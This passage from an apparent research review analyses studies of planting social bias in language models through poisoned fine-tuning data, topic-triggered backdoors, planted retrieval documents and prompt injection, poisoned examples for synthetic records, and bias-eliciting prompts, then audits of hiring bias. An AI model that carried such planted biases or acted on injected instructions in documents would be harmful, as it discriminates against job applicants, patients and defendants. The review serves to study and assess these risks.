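| Men as better leaders | 16.0 | 20.6 | 22.3 | 18.8 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | 25.2 | 19.5 | 16.4 | 15.8 | 2.5 | 5.5 |

All three models have 7 or 8 billion weights. The score combines the direction of a model's errors with their number:

score = (S − A) ÷ (S + A) × (1 − accuracy) × 100

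Every answer other than "unknown" is an error, so the score is 100 × (S − A) ÷ N, where S is the number of answers that follow the stereotype, A is the number that go against it and N is the number of stories. Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 90 of 100 stories, follows the stereotype in 8 and goes against it in 2, for a score of 6. If it then answers "unknown" to only 20, follows the stereotype in 64 and goes against it in 16, its score rises to 48, although 80% of its errors follow the stereotype in both cases. A higher score can therefore mean stronger prejudice, less caution or both.

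Llama's prejudice against Muslims must have grown, because fewer "unknown" answers alone can't explain the rise in its score. The original model already gave a wrong answer to 60% to 70% of the unsettled stories about the targeted groups, but its score for Muslims was only 2.4, so its wrong answers were split almost evenly between the stereotype and its opposite. After training, the score was 48.8. Even if the student never answered "unknown", its stereotyped answers must have outnumbered the opposite ones by about three to one. OLMo's rise on male leadership, from 17.0 to 39.3, is less clear. If the original OLMo answered "unknown" to more than 57% of those stories, giving that answer less often could account for the whole rise.

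Reporting the peak also makes the attack look more effective, because a victim would not know when in training the model is most biased. It makes little difference for Llama's stories, where the average rise was 21.6 points after three passes over the data and 22.0 after six. For Llama's code, the average rise was 13.2 points after three passes but 4.5 after six, compared with 15.8 in the table.

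Some of the smaller rises come from only a few answers. The scores for Muslims are all multiples of 1/82, so the test probably had 82 questions about them. Mistral's rise of 2.4 points after training on code would then come from two answers, and Llama's rise of 46.3 points from 38 answers.

### What the control runs establish

Fine-tuning on almost anything can shift a BBQ score, so it is important to compare the biased students with students trained on similar text without the planted bias. Cho and colleagues ran these controls only on Llama. The results below are averages over the four stereotypes for students trained on stories for three passes. The ordinary teacher in the second row apparently received the same hidden instructions as the misaligned one.

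| Teacher | Hidden instruction | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | +0.9 |
| Ordinary | Stereotype | −3.4 |
| Misaligned | None | +4.7 |
| Misaligned | Stereotype | +21.6 |

These controls are good evidence that the attack works on Llama. Cho and colleagues also attribute about 78% of the effect to the instruction, by subtracting the third row from the fourth. That calculation assumes that the effects of the two ingredients add up. If they did, the last row would be close to zero, because the instruction alone lowered the score. The attack needs both ingredients together, so it makes little sense to attribute a share of the effect to each.

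The researchers had no such controls for Mistral and OLMo, but they did check whether scores also rose for groups they had not targeted. After three passes, Mistral's score rose by 35.4 points for Muslims and by an average of 2.5 for other religious groups. In other cases, the increase was less selective. Llama's score rose by 16.0 points for men and 8.4 for other genders. The researchers report this check for only eight of the twelve combinations of model and stereotype.

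Training on math problems from a biased teacher had no such effect, probably because a correct solution leaves a writer few choices. The largest rise was 2.5 points, but Llama's score for Muslims fell by 26.8 points after three passes over the problems. Since training on math can change a score that much, a rise of 5 or 10 points in a model without controls is weak evidence that it learned a stereotype.

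The attack was also much weaker when teacher and student came from different model families, which is the more realistic case for a company that buys data of unknown origin. After three passes, stories from Llama raised Mistral's average by 6.6 points, compared with 19.3 for Mistral's own stories. Llama's stories lowered OLMo's average by 2.7 points. These results are evidence against the formula's assumption that φ is about the same in different families.

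In a test on Qwen3, a model with 32 billion weights, Llama's stories still raised the score for Muslims by 23.2 points, but the scores for the other three stereotypes rose by 3.4 points or less. It seems likely that the attack failed for those three groups and Qwen3 mostly kept answering "unknown". Cho and colleagues suggest instead that the score had little room to move because the original Qwen3 answered "unknown" at least 94% of the time, but a score that starts near zero can still rise across almost the whole scale.

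### Free answers and general ability

The bias also appeared when Cho and colleagues asked Llama students open questions instead of multiple-choice ones and had GPT-4o judge the answers. The share of biased answers started at about 20% for each stereotype and rose by 26.4 percentage points for the one about Muslims, 49.6 for the one about Black people and 61.6 for the one about poor people. This is nearly the reverse of the order on BBQ, where Muslims were by far the worst affected. A BBQ score is evidently a poor guide to how strongly a planted stereotype will show in ordinary conversation.

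The researchers also tried to plant the opposite ideas, such as that Black people are academic. The corresponding share then rose by only 2.4 to 4.6 points, and any one of these rises could be due to chance. They argue that the attack injects a new bias rather than just bringing out an old one, because its effect is so specific to the targeted group. But the difference between the two directions is more useful for judging risk, because it supports the suspicion that an attacker who reinforces an inherited stereotype gets much further than one who works against it.

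The claim that the attack leaves a model's general ability intact is doubtful. Cho and colleagues report that scores on tests of science, math and programming changed by 0.03 to 0.12 percentage points. Each test has roughly 500 to 1,300 questions, so a single answer is worth about 0.1 or 0.2 points, and fine-tuning on stories would normally change scores by more than that. The researchers may have mislabeled fractions as percentage points. If so, Llama lost 12 percentage points in science and 9 in math, which would give its owner good reason to investigate.

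Not all of the text was harmless, either. One safety filter flagged 155 of the 3,700 stories in the set about Muslims, 36 of them for unethical content, a category that includes hate speech and discrimination. None expressed the planted stereotype, but one contained a request for a vivid account of cruelty in Catholic history. The misaligned teacher probably left some general nastiness in the data, which may have helped transmit the bias.

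### When the builder plants the bias

A company that builds a model can poison all of its fine-tuning data, because it doesn't have to hide the poisoning from anyone else involved in training. It only needs the finished model to look good enough for others to adopt. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, with more than 1,000 evaluations, mainly on Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. They poisoned 5%, 33%, 50% or 100% of the fine-tuning examples to try to make the model more positive or more negative about abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI. GPT-5-nano then rated how negative the answers were, from 0 to 1.

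The unmodified model scored 0.13. In the most effective attack, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to answer questions about the topic negatively, then trained Llama on those answers without the instruction. This raised the average to 0.37, or 0.48 when each slanted passage followed a normal answer. Other attacks also used the topic as the trigger but used answers written by Llama itself. They averaged 0.21 to 0.29, not much above the 0.17 to 0.22 of attacks that used inserted words as triggers. Das and colleagues conclude that topics are generally better triggers than words for planting negative bias, but this depends heavily on the attack that used GPT-4's text.

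Which model wrote the poisoned answers seems to have mattered more than how much of the training set they made up. With GPT-4's answers, poisoning 5% of the set was about as effective as poisoning all of it. With Llama's own answers and ordinary fine-tuning, the scores stayed between 0.11 and 0.17 until the whole set was poisoned, then jumped to between 0.24 and 0.58, depending on the topic. Das and colleagues attribute the difference to the higher quality of GPT-4's writing. Llama 2 is also a cautious model, and its criticism may have been too mild to have much effect.

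The positive attacks had little effect. The lowest score in any of them was 0.10, only 0.03 below the starting point. The researchers give two reasons. The model was already positive, and the positive training texts were less predictable to it than the negative ones, so training had to change the model more. Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to the model, was 6.1 to 7.5 for the positive texts and 5.4 to 6.0 for the negative ones.

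The rating scale probably contributed too. It measures only negativity, and GPT-5-nano was instructed to give zero to anything positive or supportive, so a model that went from balanced to gushing about OpenAI could score about the same before and after. The experiment shows that hostility is easy to plant, but it doesn't show that favoritism is hard to plant. This matters in hiring, where favoring one group can exclude another as effectively as hostility can.

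Most of the slanted models kept their general knowledge. They scored between 43% and 46% on MMLU, a broad academic exam, compared with 46% for the original Llama.

None of the three topics is a group of people, and two are heavily political. Safety training generally allows a model to criticize a politician or a company but discourages it from insulting a religion or race. Planting prejudice against a protected group could therefore take more effort than these results suggest. This might not hold if the builder removes the safety training, which a builder is free to do.

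### Close calls and clear evidence

No model in these experiments screened applicants, prioritized patients or recommended loans. The closest example to a decision is a single answer reported by Cho and colleagues, who asked OLMo whether a company should choose a man or a woman with identical qualifications as chief executive. The original model declined to decide by gender. The student model with the planted stereotype recommended the man because of his "more commanding presence". The researchers took this example from their most biased version of the model and do not report how often it gave such answers.

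As in BBQ's ambiguous stories, the text gives no good reason to prefer either person, whereas a real application usually gives many. BBQ also has versions of its stories that include clear evidence. These could show whether a planted stereotype overrides that evidence, but Cho and colleagues report results only for the ambiguous versions.

A planted stereotype would reduce a group's selections much more if it overrode clear evidence than if it affected only close calls. Suppose a clean tool would select applicants from this group and the most favored group at equal rates, and a fifth of those it would select from this group are close calls. If the stereotype turns 40% of those close calls into rejections, the group loses 8% of its places, and the impact ratio falls to 0.92 if nothing changes for the most favored group. If the stereotype also overrides clear evidence and turns 40% of all the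 group's selections into rejections, the ratio falls to 0.60.

The dialect attack would also need input that contains the dialect. People mostly write résumés in standard English, so the trigger would appear more often in chat interviews, transcripts of spoken answers and messages to a clinic. An insulting reply in any of these would quickly lead to complaints. The harm would be harder to notice if the model learned to give lower scores or worse advice in polite language. The blog post's medical answers are the only result of this kind.

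Cho and colleagues planted a stereotype about Black people's athletic and intellectual ability, but the BBQ questions they used to measure it include some about who committed a crime. If the rise they measured extends to those questions, a model can generalize from one stereotype to judgments the attacker never mentioned, such as whether an applicant is trustworthy. That would make a spillover into decisions more plausible.

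It is also unclear how long these stereotypes would last. Cho and colleagues trained their student models only on the biased teacher's text, whereas a company would usually mix in other data. Neither they nor Abbas and colleagues trained the finished models further on clean data, a step that removed most of the planted refusals in the SAI experiments. The missing experiment would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could mix the poison into a realistic hiring dataset, give the clean and poisoned models the same applications with only the dialect or religion changed, and compare the selection rates.

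## Poisoning the documents and examples a model reads

An attacker can also bias a model without changing its weights, by planting text in the documents it retrieves or the examples it imitates. Deleting the text ends its direct effect, but anything already built from the biased answers, such as training data for another program, keeps the bias.

### How retrieved documents shape an answer

In retrieval-augmented generation, the search program often compares the user's question with the stored documents by turning each text into a vector, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Amplification in RAG*, describe the model's answer as a sum over the retrieved documents:

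P(y | q) = Σ P(y | q, d) × P(d | q)

Here *q* is the question, *y* is an answer and *d* is one of the retrieved documents. P(d | q) is the probability that the search program picks *d* for this question, and it acts as the document's weight. P(y | q, d) is the probability that the model gives answer *y* after reading *q* and *d*.

Suppose the model has a 10% chance of giving a stereotyped answer after reading an ordinary document and a 90% chance after reading a planted one. If the planted document has half the total weight, the overall chance is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50%. If it has a tenth of the weight, the chance is 18%. An attacker can therefore try to make the document more persuasive or make the search program rank it higher.

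A large store of documents offers little protection. One planted document among a million is a poisoning rate of 0.0001%, but if the search program returns it along with four others, it is a fifth of the documents the model reads.

The formula simplifies how most systems work. Wang and colleagues' own system puts all the retrieved documents into one prompt, so the model can compare them and may give less weight to one that contradicts the rest.

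### Retrieval without an attacker

Ordinary documents can also change how biased a model's answers are, and studies have found both increases and decreases. *No Free Lunch* (2024) found that retrieval can make a model less fair even when the documents are clean. Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, tested more than 13 types of bias and were surprised to find that retrieval reduced bias. Having the model reason step by step before answering made it more accurate but increased the bias.

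Mentioning a group in a query can also change which documents the model is given. *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an experiment with 2,100 pairs of queries that differed only in a demographic term. In 599 pairs (28.5%), changing the term changed how toxic the top four retrieved documents were. The experiment involved no attacker, but it suggests how one could target a group. For example, an attacker could plant a document that mainly matches queries about Muslims. The word "Muslim" in a query would then act as the trigger, and most other answers would be unaffected.

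### Planted documents and stereotyped answers

Wang and colleagues planted documents that presented stereotypes as credible information, and some of the documents cited invented studies. They tested GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion weights and Llama 3 with 8 billion. For age and race, they used questions about older people and Asian people from StereoSet, a fill-in-the-blank test that offers a stereotyped, an opposite and an unrelated answer. For gender and disability, they used BBQ questions with a positive slant, such as who does well in math, and others with a negative slant.

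The table shows the share of stereotyped answers before and after the attack:

| Test | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 20% → 70% | 10% → 60% | 5% → 50% | 20% → 90% |
| Race | 35% → 50% | 35% → 50% | 25% → 50% | 30% → 55% |
| Gender, positive | 33% → 80% | 13% → 60% | 5% → 53% | 13% → 80% |
| Gender, negative | 33% → 80% | 33% → 67% | 50% → 60% | 40% → 60% |
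| Disability, positive | 33% → 60% | 13% → 40% | 7% → 60% | 27% → 60% |
| Disability, negative | 47% → 67% | 13% → 60% | 53% → 73% | 40% → 67% |

The share rose in all 24 comparisons, but the tests were probably very small. Wang and colleagues do not say how many questions they used. All the StereoSet rates are multiples of 1/20 and nearly all the BBQ rates are multiples of 1/15, which suggests that each StereoSet test had 20 questions and each BBQ test had 15.

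If so, Llama's stereotyped answers about age rose from 4 to 18 out of 20, and chance would almost never produce a change that large. The increases for race come from only three to five answers per model. Any one of them could be due to chance, but all four models moved in the same direction, which is some evidence of a real effect. Wang and colleagues also emphasize that Qwen's stereotyped answers about age increased tenfold, but this probably means that they went from one answer to ten. Llama's increase was larger in percentage points, but it was only 4.5-fold because Llama started from a higher rate.

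GPT-4o-mini's results on the positive gender questions are consistent with the model choosing the man five times, the woman five times and neither five times before the attack, and the man 12 times and the woman once afterwards.

A score that only compares groups can miss this kind of damage. Wang and colleagues combined two such comparisons into a fairness score, where 1 means the model treats a protected group and everyone else alike. For Llama and age, the score improved slightly, from 0.842 to 0.855, while stereotyped answers rose from 20% to 90%. The score may have missed this rise because the poisoned model stereotyped younger people about as often as older ones.

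### What the attacker has to control

The attack requires much more access than adding a document. Wang and colleagues changed the stored vectors of their documents to bring them closer to the expected questions, put these documents at the front of the search index so that they would rank first in near-ties, and changed the prompt that presents the documents to the model. After each biased answer, they could add a new document based on it. A job applicant who uploads a résumé could not do most of these things. Someone with this much control over a company's software could simply instruct the model to discriminate.

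Part of the attack may work without such access, however. BM25, one of the search programs in the experiment, ranks documents by the words they share with the question and does not use vectors. It still retrieved a planted document for every question, although on some tests it ranked one first only about 80% of the time. Altered vectors cannot explain this, so the documents' wording was probably enough to get them retrieved. Wang and colleagues did not test the components one at a time, so it is unknown whether the documents would have influenced the models as much without the altered prompt.

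They compared their attack with two simpler ones, using GPT-4o-mini and the gender questions. With documents designed only to rank highly and mislead the model, 57% of answers to positive questions and 50% of answers to negative ones were stereotyped. Hiding instructions in documents, a form of prompt injection, produced rates of 75% and 74%. The full attack reached 80% on both.

But the three attacks started from different baselines. Dividing each rate by the published amplification factor gives starting rates between 27% and 50%. On the positive questions, the document-only attack raised the rate about 17 points above its baseline, and the full attack raised it about 47. If each test had about 15 questions, 17 points is two or three answers, which could be chance. The evidence is therefore weakest for the document-only attack, which is the easiest for an outsider to carry out.

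The documents an outsider plants could all be true. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) examines attacks that shift a model's position by using only true arguments for one side. According to the paper, attackers may be able to introduce such material through web crawling, user uploads and automated data feeds. In hiring, a collection of accurate reports about older employees who struggled with new software could bias a model against older applicants, and a fact-checker would find no errors in it.

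Few researchers have tried to make retrieval discriminate. In August 2026, the survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* described only two attacks of this kind, the one by Wang and colleagues and one called BiasRAG. BiasRAG plants a backdoor in the program that turns questions into vectors, so the attacker needs access to that program's training.

Biased remarks stored in an agent's memory can also bias its later answers. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) found this effect in *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, although some commercial models hardly changed.

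### From planted examples to synthetic records

Planted examples can affect people the language model never assesses. An organization with few records may use a language model to generate synthetic data. It puts real cases in the prompt, has the model write thousands of similar ones, and trains an ordinary classifier on them. People who later use the classifier may not know that a language model wrote its training data.

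Recasens and colleagues followed bias from the prompt to predictions about real people. They imagined several contributors pooling 80 example records, with an attacker supplying 24 of them (30%) or 48 (60%). The attacker's records linked one group to a chosen outcome but otherwise looked ordinary. The model wrote 5,000 new records from these examples. The researchers then trained classifiers on the new records and tested them on real data.

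The experiments used four models that anyone can download: Granite (8 billion weights), Mistral (7 billion), its larger relative Mixtral, and Qwen (70 billion). The main datasets were Adult (US census records used to predict income), Compas (the criminal records used in earlier poisoning experiments), and medical records used to predict diabetes and thyroid disease.

Recasens and colleagues describe the generated records as a mixture:

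D_G ≈ (1 − α) × D₀ + α × Φ(D_P)

D_G is the distribution of the generated records, or how often each combination of traits and outcomes appears in them. D₀ is the distribution the model would generate without any examples, so it includes the model's inherited bias. D_P is the distribution of the examples in the prompt, and Φ stands for how the model reproduces those examples. α, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the examples influence the output.

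Suppose that, without examples, a model would record half of all Black defendants as reoffending. The prompt contains 56 honest examples, including 24 Black defendants, of whom 12 reoffended. An attacker adds 24 more Black defendants, all of whom reoffended. Now 36 of the 48 Black defendants in the examples, or 75%, reoffended.

This example applies the formula only to the records of Black defendants and assumes that the model reproduces rates exactly. If α is 0.6, the rate in the generated records is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 75% = 65%. If the rate for other defendants stays at 45%, the gap grows from 5 points to 20. If α is 0.9, the rate for Black defendants is 72.5% and the gap is 27.5 points.

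The formula is a way of thinking about the problem, not a tested law. Recasens and colleagues measured how much the generated records changed when they changed the examples, but they did not estimate α.

### What the models copied

The models followed the examples closely. When the researchers raised the share of Black people in the prompt, the share in the generated records rose roughly linearly. The models also copied links between a group and an outcome. When more of the women in the examples had high incomes, more of the women that Mixtral generated did too, while the rate for men stayed near 50%. Mistral was less precise and also changed the records of men. Qwen, the largest model, responded most strongly. Models that are better at learning from examples seem easier to mislead with them.

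Adding examples to a prompt can strengthen or weaken an attack. With the poisoned share held constant, the models imitated the prompt more closely with 80 examples than with 20, so an organization that adds examples to make its synthetic data more realistic may also strengthen an attack. But if the attacker can supply only 24 records, adding 80 clean ones to the original 80 would reduce the poisoned share from 30% to 15%.

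Checking sex and race separately can also miss a planted pattern. In one test, the researchers altered the examples so that Black women and white men had high incomes more often, and white women and Black men less often. Granite reproduced the pattern. If the four groups are equally large, such changes can cancel out in the averages for each sex and each race.

The main prompts told the models to mirror the patterns in the examples, but the bias also spread without that instruction. Recasens and colleagues found this when they repeated the test with Mistral and Granite, using a prompt that asked only for realistic records.

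### The Compas results

The Compas experiment is the clearest case of harm to a protected group. The attacker's examples linked Black defendants to reoffending. In the table, a gap is how many percentage points more common that outcome was for Black defendants than for others. Each cell gives the results with 0, 24 and 48 poisoned examples, in that order.

| Model | Gap in generated records | Gap in predictions about real people | F1 score |
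|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 13 / 25 / 33 | 12 / 32 / 29 | 0.59 / 0.56 / 0.57 |
| Mistral | 19 / 38 / 43 | 5 / 27 / 35 | 0.52 / 0.49 / 0.55 |
| Mixtral | 14 / 25 / 41 | 23 / 27 / 43 | 0.54 / 0.53 / 0.53 |
| Qwen | 51 / 72 / 85 | 34 / 43 / 57 | 0.56 / 0.56 / 0.56 |

A classifier trained on real records had a gap of 13 points and an F1 score of 0.62. F1 combines the share of reoffenders a classifier finds with the share of people it flags who do reoffend. Recasens and colleagues average it over the two outcomes.

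The attack widened the gap in predictions for every model, and 24 poisoned examples were enough to add about 20 points for Granite and Mistral. But the effect on predictions did not always match the effect on the generated records. With 24 poisoned examples, Mixtral's records became 11 points more biased, while the predictions changed by only 4 points. For Granite, doubling the poisoned examples to 48 widened the gap in the records but not in the predictions.

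The F1 scores hardly changed, so an owner who checked only the classifier's overall performance would not notice the attack. However, random guessing would score about 0.5 on this task, and the scores hardly changed partly because the classifier was already weak. A careful court might reject it for poor performance before considering whether it was fair.

Even with clean examples, Qwen generated records with a gap of 51 points, about four times the gap in the predictions of the classifier trained on real records. With 24 poisoned examples, the gap grew by 21 points to 72. A court would therefore be wrong to blame the attacker for the whole gap, since 51 of the 72 points arose without poisoning.

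Chance alone can give a prompt almost as large a gap as the attack did. Recasens and colleagues drew 1,000 clean prompts of 80 Compas records each. In 95% of them, the gap was between 35 points against Black defendants and 11 points in their favor. The poisoned examples they compared with these had gaps of 40 points (with 24 poisoned records) and 36 points (with 48), just outside that range. An organization with only 80 records would therefore have trouble recognizing an attack from the size of the gap alone.

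Removing race from the classifier's input reduced the effect, but the gap still grew slightly as the share of poisoned examples increased, probably because other fields in the generated records had become associated with both race and reoffending.

The exact size of the effect on predictions is uncertain because the reported figures conflict. The results in the table come from a type of classifier called a random forest. In a separate comparison of classifiers trained on Granite's records, Recasens and colleagues report that the random forest's gap fell from 52 to 41 points with 48 poisoned examples, whereas in the table it rises from 12 to 29. Both sets of figures appear to describe the same experiment, and the reported variation of one or two points is too small to explain the difference. The gap grew by 4 to 10 points for the other three types of classifier in that comparison. The evidence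 that planted examples bias the generated records is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular effect on a later decision.

Even the smallest attack required the attacker to supply 30% of the prompt, a far higher share than in most of the fine-tuning experiments, but this amounted to only 24 short records. If the effect on the Compas records was proportional, each planted record widened the gap by half a point to one point. A single dishonest contributor with one or two records would probably make little difference.

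### When the gap shrinks

On the diabetes data, the attack narrowed the gap in predictions between age groups. Younger people have diabetes less often, and the attacker's examples linked people aged 21 to 30 to the disease. With 48 poisoned examples, the gap fell from 32 to 24 points for Granite and from 37 to 19 for Qwen. Someone who looked only at this gap, called the demographic parity difference, would conclude that the classifier had become fairer, even though the attacker had pushed it toward diagnosing young people with a disease they might not have.

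On the census data, the attacker linked a group of married women to high incomes. If a bank used such predictions to approve loans, the attack would favor these women. It could still hurt other applicants if the bank had a fixed amount to lend.

Recasens and colleagues also tried the attack on bank marketing records, which were used to predict who would open a savings product. Both models they tested generated more biased records. But the later predictions became only modestly more biased with Granite's records and hardly changed with Mixtral's. A classifier may ignore a planted link if other fields predict the outcome better.

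### Prompts that draw out prejudice

A user can also push a model toward prejudice through the wording of a request, without planting documents or examples. In *Understanding Large Language Model Vulnerabilities to Social Bias Attacks*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 2. They wrote requests that invited biased answers about gender, race or religion, then added either wording that pressed the model to comply or text that a program had optimized for the same purpose. They used GPT-4 to judge whether each answer was biased.

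In these tests, the attacker was also the person who received the answer, so nobody else was directly affected. Such wording could lead to discrimination if a recruiter used it to get a prejudiced assessment, or if someone hid it in a document that a screening model reads.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models are generally more vulnerable to attacks involving gender than to those involving race or religion. Gender did produce the most biased answers in 16 of the 30 combinations of model and attack, compared with 10 for religion and 3 for race, with one tie. But the models also gave more biased answers about gender before the attacks. These are averages over the ten models and three kinds of attack, calculated from the published rates:

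| Subject | Biased answers without an attack | Biased answers under attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 35% | 45% | 10 points |
| Religion | 30% | 43% | 13 points |
| Race | 25% | 37% | 12 points |

The attacks therefore increased bias least for gender. The final rate was high because the rate was already high before the attacks. The researchers used different requests for each subject, and the starting rate for gender may have been high because those requests were easier to answer in a biased way.

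Vulnerability varied much more among the ten models, all now old, than among the subjects. Under the three attacks, GPT-4 gave biased answers to at most 14% of the requests on any subject, while the largest Pythia model, which had no safety training, reached 90%. Even GPT-4 was more vulnerable when the researchers optimized one string on requests about all three subjects together. Its rate of biased answers rose from 7% to 22% for gender, from zero to 15% for race and from zero to 11% for religion.

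## From a biased answer to a decision about a person

The harm a biased answer does depends on the form in which it reaches an employer or clinic, whether the people there correct it, and how the model treated different groups before any attack. Poisoning can add to an existing gap between groups or counteract it.

### Summaries, scores, rankings and refusals

A summary can bias a decision by leaving out information about an applicant, because the reader judges the applicant on what remains. The poisoned résumé tool described earlier turned missing summaries into rejections in this way. If the model refuses to answer, the reader gets no information from it, so the outcome depends on whether someone reads the applicant's file instead.

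A score can carry a bias that is too small to notice in any single file. Suppose a group's scores follow a bell curve with average *m* and standard deviation *s* (a measure of spread), and the employer invites everyone who scores at least *t*:

selection rate = 1 − Φ((t − m) ÷ s)

When an attack lowers one group's scores by a fixed amount, the impact ratio (the lower selection rate divided by the higher) falls further if the employer is more selective. Suppose two groups' scores would both follow a bell curve with an average of 65 and a standard deviation of 10, but an attack lowers one group's scores by 2 points. With a cutoff of 57, the tool selects 79% of the unaffected group and 73% of the other, a ratio of 0.92. With a cutoff of 73, it selects 21% and 16%, a ratio of 0.75. With a cutoff of 85, it selects 2.3% and 1.4%, a ratio of 0.61.

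A yes-or-no recommendation is cruder than a score. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, compared six forms of output from four recent, freely downloadable models. They used 210 synthetic résumés for 14 jobs in India, adding or removing qualifications to see whether the output changed. Scores from 0 to 100 were the most sensitive to these changes. For a software job, one model's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the résumé lost three required qualifications, yet the model shortlisted every version when it had to answer yes or no. A yes-or-no answer could hide a bias in the same way, and the bias would then appear if the employer started ranking applicants by score.

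The choice of model can also determine which candidates pass screening. Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, had three models judge the same 463 job-candidate pairs. A small DeepSeek model rated 80% of the candidates as at least a potential match, while Gemini 2.5 Flash rated only 20% that highly.

The order of candidates can also skew rankings and direct comparisons. When Roy and colleagues asked four models to pick the better of two résumés, all four favored the one presented second. Two of them chose the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. If software feeds in files alphabetically, surnames determine the order, and surnames are linked to ethnicity.

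Comparison can also bring out prejudice. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* describes an experiment in which models judged tweets that had the same meaning but were written in either African American Vernacular English (AAVE) or standard English. The models showed stronger bias when they saw both versions together than when they rated each one separately. When a model ranks two equal candidates, even a tiny preference can decide their order.

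### How unpoisoned models treat names

The largest recent audit of names found small gaps, which favored Black applicants in most of the newer models. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models on fictitious applications for 6,006 real entry-level jobs in the United States. They created four pairs of applications per job, or 24,024 pairs for each model. The applications in each pair differed only in the name, which was distinctively Black in one and distinctively white in the other. The model answered yes or no to offering a phone interview.

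GPT-3.5-turbo, from May 2023, accepted applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. That gap is slightly larger than the 1.6 points an earlier field experiment found among human recruiters at 108 large companies. Of the 13 models released since 2024, nine significantly favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results lose significance after a correction for the number of models tested.

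The pattern for sex was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 points, while 10 of the 12 later models with complete data favored women by 0.2 to 5.8 points.

Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal across model generations and suggest that later training to align models with human values caused it, but they did not test that explanation. The audit is good evidence that most of these newer models don't mark down Black names in yes-or-no decisions on entry-level jobs. It is weak evidence about what models in general did in 2023, because it included only one model from the older generation.

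Small average gaps can hide many changed decisions. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, the model with the largest racial gap, swapping the name changed the answer in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. The 3.01-point gap implies that roughly 2,180 of these changes favored the Black name and 1,460 favored the white one. Most of the changes cancel out in the average, but that does not help an applicant who lost an interview because of a name.

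An inherited gap in one direction can also hide an attack in the other. If an attacker poisoned this Llama model so that Black applicants lost three points, the gap would be close to zero, and an auditor who looked only at the gap would judge the poisoned model fairer than the clean one. A larger attack would be easier to see, as with the poisoned résumé tool, whose 25-point gap is several times larger than any racial or gender gap that Gao and colleagues found.

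Other tests have given less reassuring results. Roy and colleagues cite a large experiment by An and colleagues (2025) in which several models gave higher scores to women's names but lower scores to Black men's names. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports statistically significant gender effects in several commercial chatbots that assessed candidates for jobs in finance or human resources. For Grok, the effect of gender also depended on race.

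The biggest gaps come from a test of rankings in simulated résumé screening. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) reports significant discrimination, especially against Black men. The University of Washington, where Wilson and Caliskan work, says the three models tested favored white-associated names 85% of the time and never favored Black men's names over white men's.

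These models turn each text into a vector and rank résumés by how close their vectors are to the job description's. Wilson, Sim and colleagues used the same procedure to prepare a later experiment in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). When they compared white and Black men, about 83% of the résumés in the top tenth of the ranking had white names. If each group supplied half of the résumés, the impact ratio is about 0.20.

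The form of the output probably explains part of the difference from the 2026 audit. A yes-or-no answer changes only if the name pushes it across a threshold, whereas a ranking has to put one of two equal résumés first. A poisoned model that produced a two-point gap in yes-or-no answers could therefore do much more harm as a ranking tool. But the ranking models were also older and built for a different purpose, and nobody has tested the same models both ways on the same résumés.

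Roy and colleagues found that names, including Indian surnames associated with disadvantaged castes, had no significant overall effect in their four models. Individual scores still differed sharply. One model gave two applicants with the same first name and the same résumé 85 each when the résumé was complete, but 55 and 78 when it lacked two required qualifications. The researchers picked out such examples afterwards, and some went in the opposite direction, so the examples indicate instability more than prejudice against a caste.

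### Dialect prejudice

An application can still point to the applicant's race after the name is removed. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can judge people less favorably because of how they write, even when race is not mentioned. The researchers tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, all now old.

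Hofmann and colleagues adapted an experiment from sociolinguistics in which people hear the same content in two dialects and judge the speakers. They gave the models tweets in AAVE and in standard English and compared the adjectives, jobs and verdicts the models associated with the writers. In one setting, the two versions had the same meaning.

The models linked AAVE to adjectives more negative than any stereotypes about African Americans recorded in surveys, including one from 1933. Yet when asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive adjectives. Developers had trained both models on human feedback, and Hofmann and colleagues conclude that this training hid the prejudice without removing it.

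The models were also less likely to match writers of AAVE with any job. The jobs they linked least to the dialect, such as professor and economist, require a degree, while those they linked most to it included cook and guard. In hypothetical criminal cases, the models were more likely to convict defendants who wrote in AAVE and to sentence them to death. Tests with Appalachian English and garbled text showed that a general bias against dialects or errors could not adequately explain the results.

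The problem persists in newer models. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports ratings by 19 models from nine organizations in the United States, Europe and China. All 19 rated writers of AAVE as less hireable on average, and the difference was statistically significant for 14. The gap in hireability averaged 0.31 points, compared with 0.77 for how professional the text sounded and 0.69 for how educated the writer seemed.

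So a model can pass an audit based on names and still penalize a dialect. The poison in the experiments by Abbas and colleagues did not have to create a link between AAVE and a bad opinion of its speakers, because most models already have one.

Gao and colleagues asked for a decision, while the dialect studies mostly measured ratings and associations. A rating that is 0.31 points lower could keep many people from getting an interview, or hardly any, depending on the cutoff and how widely ratings vary.

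### Emergency calls and a deliberately biased model

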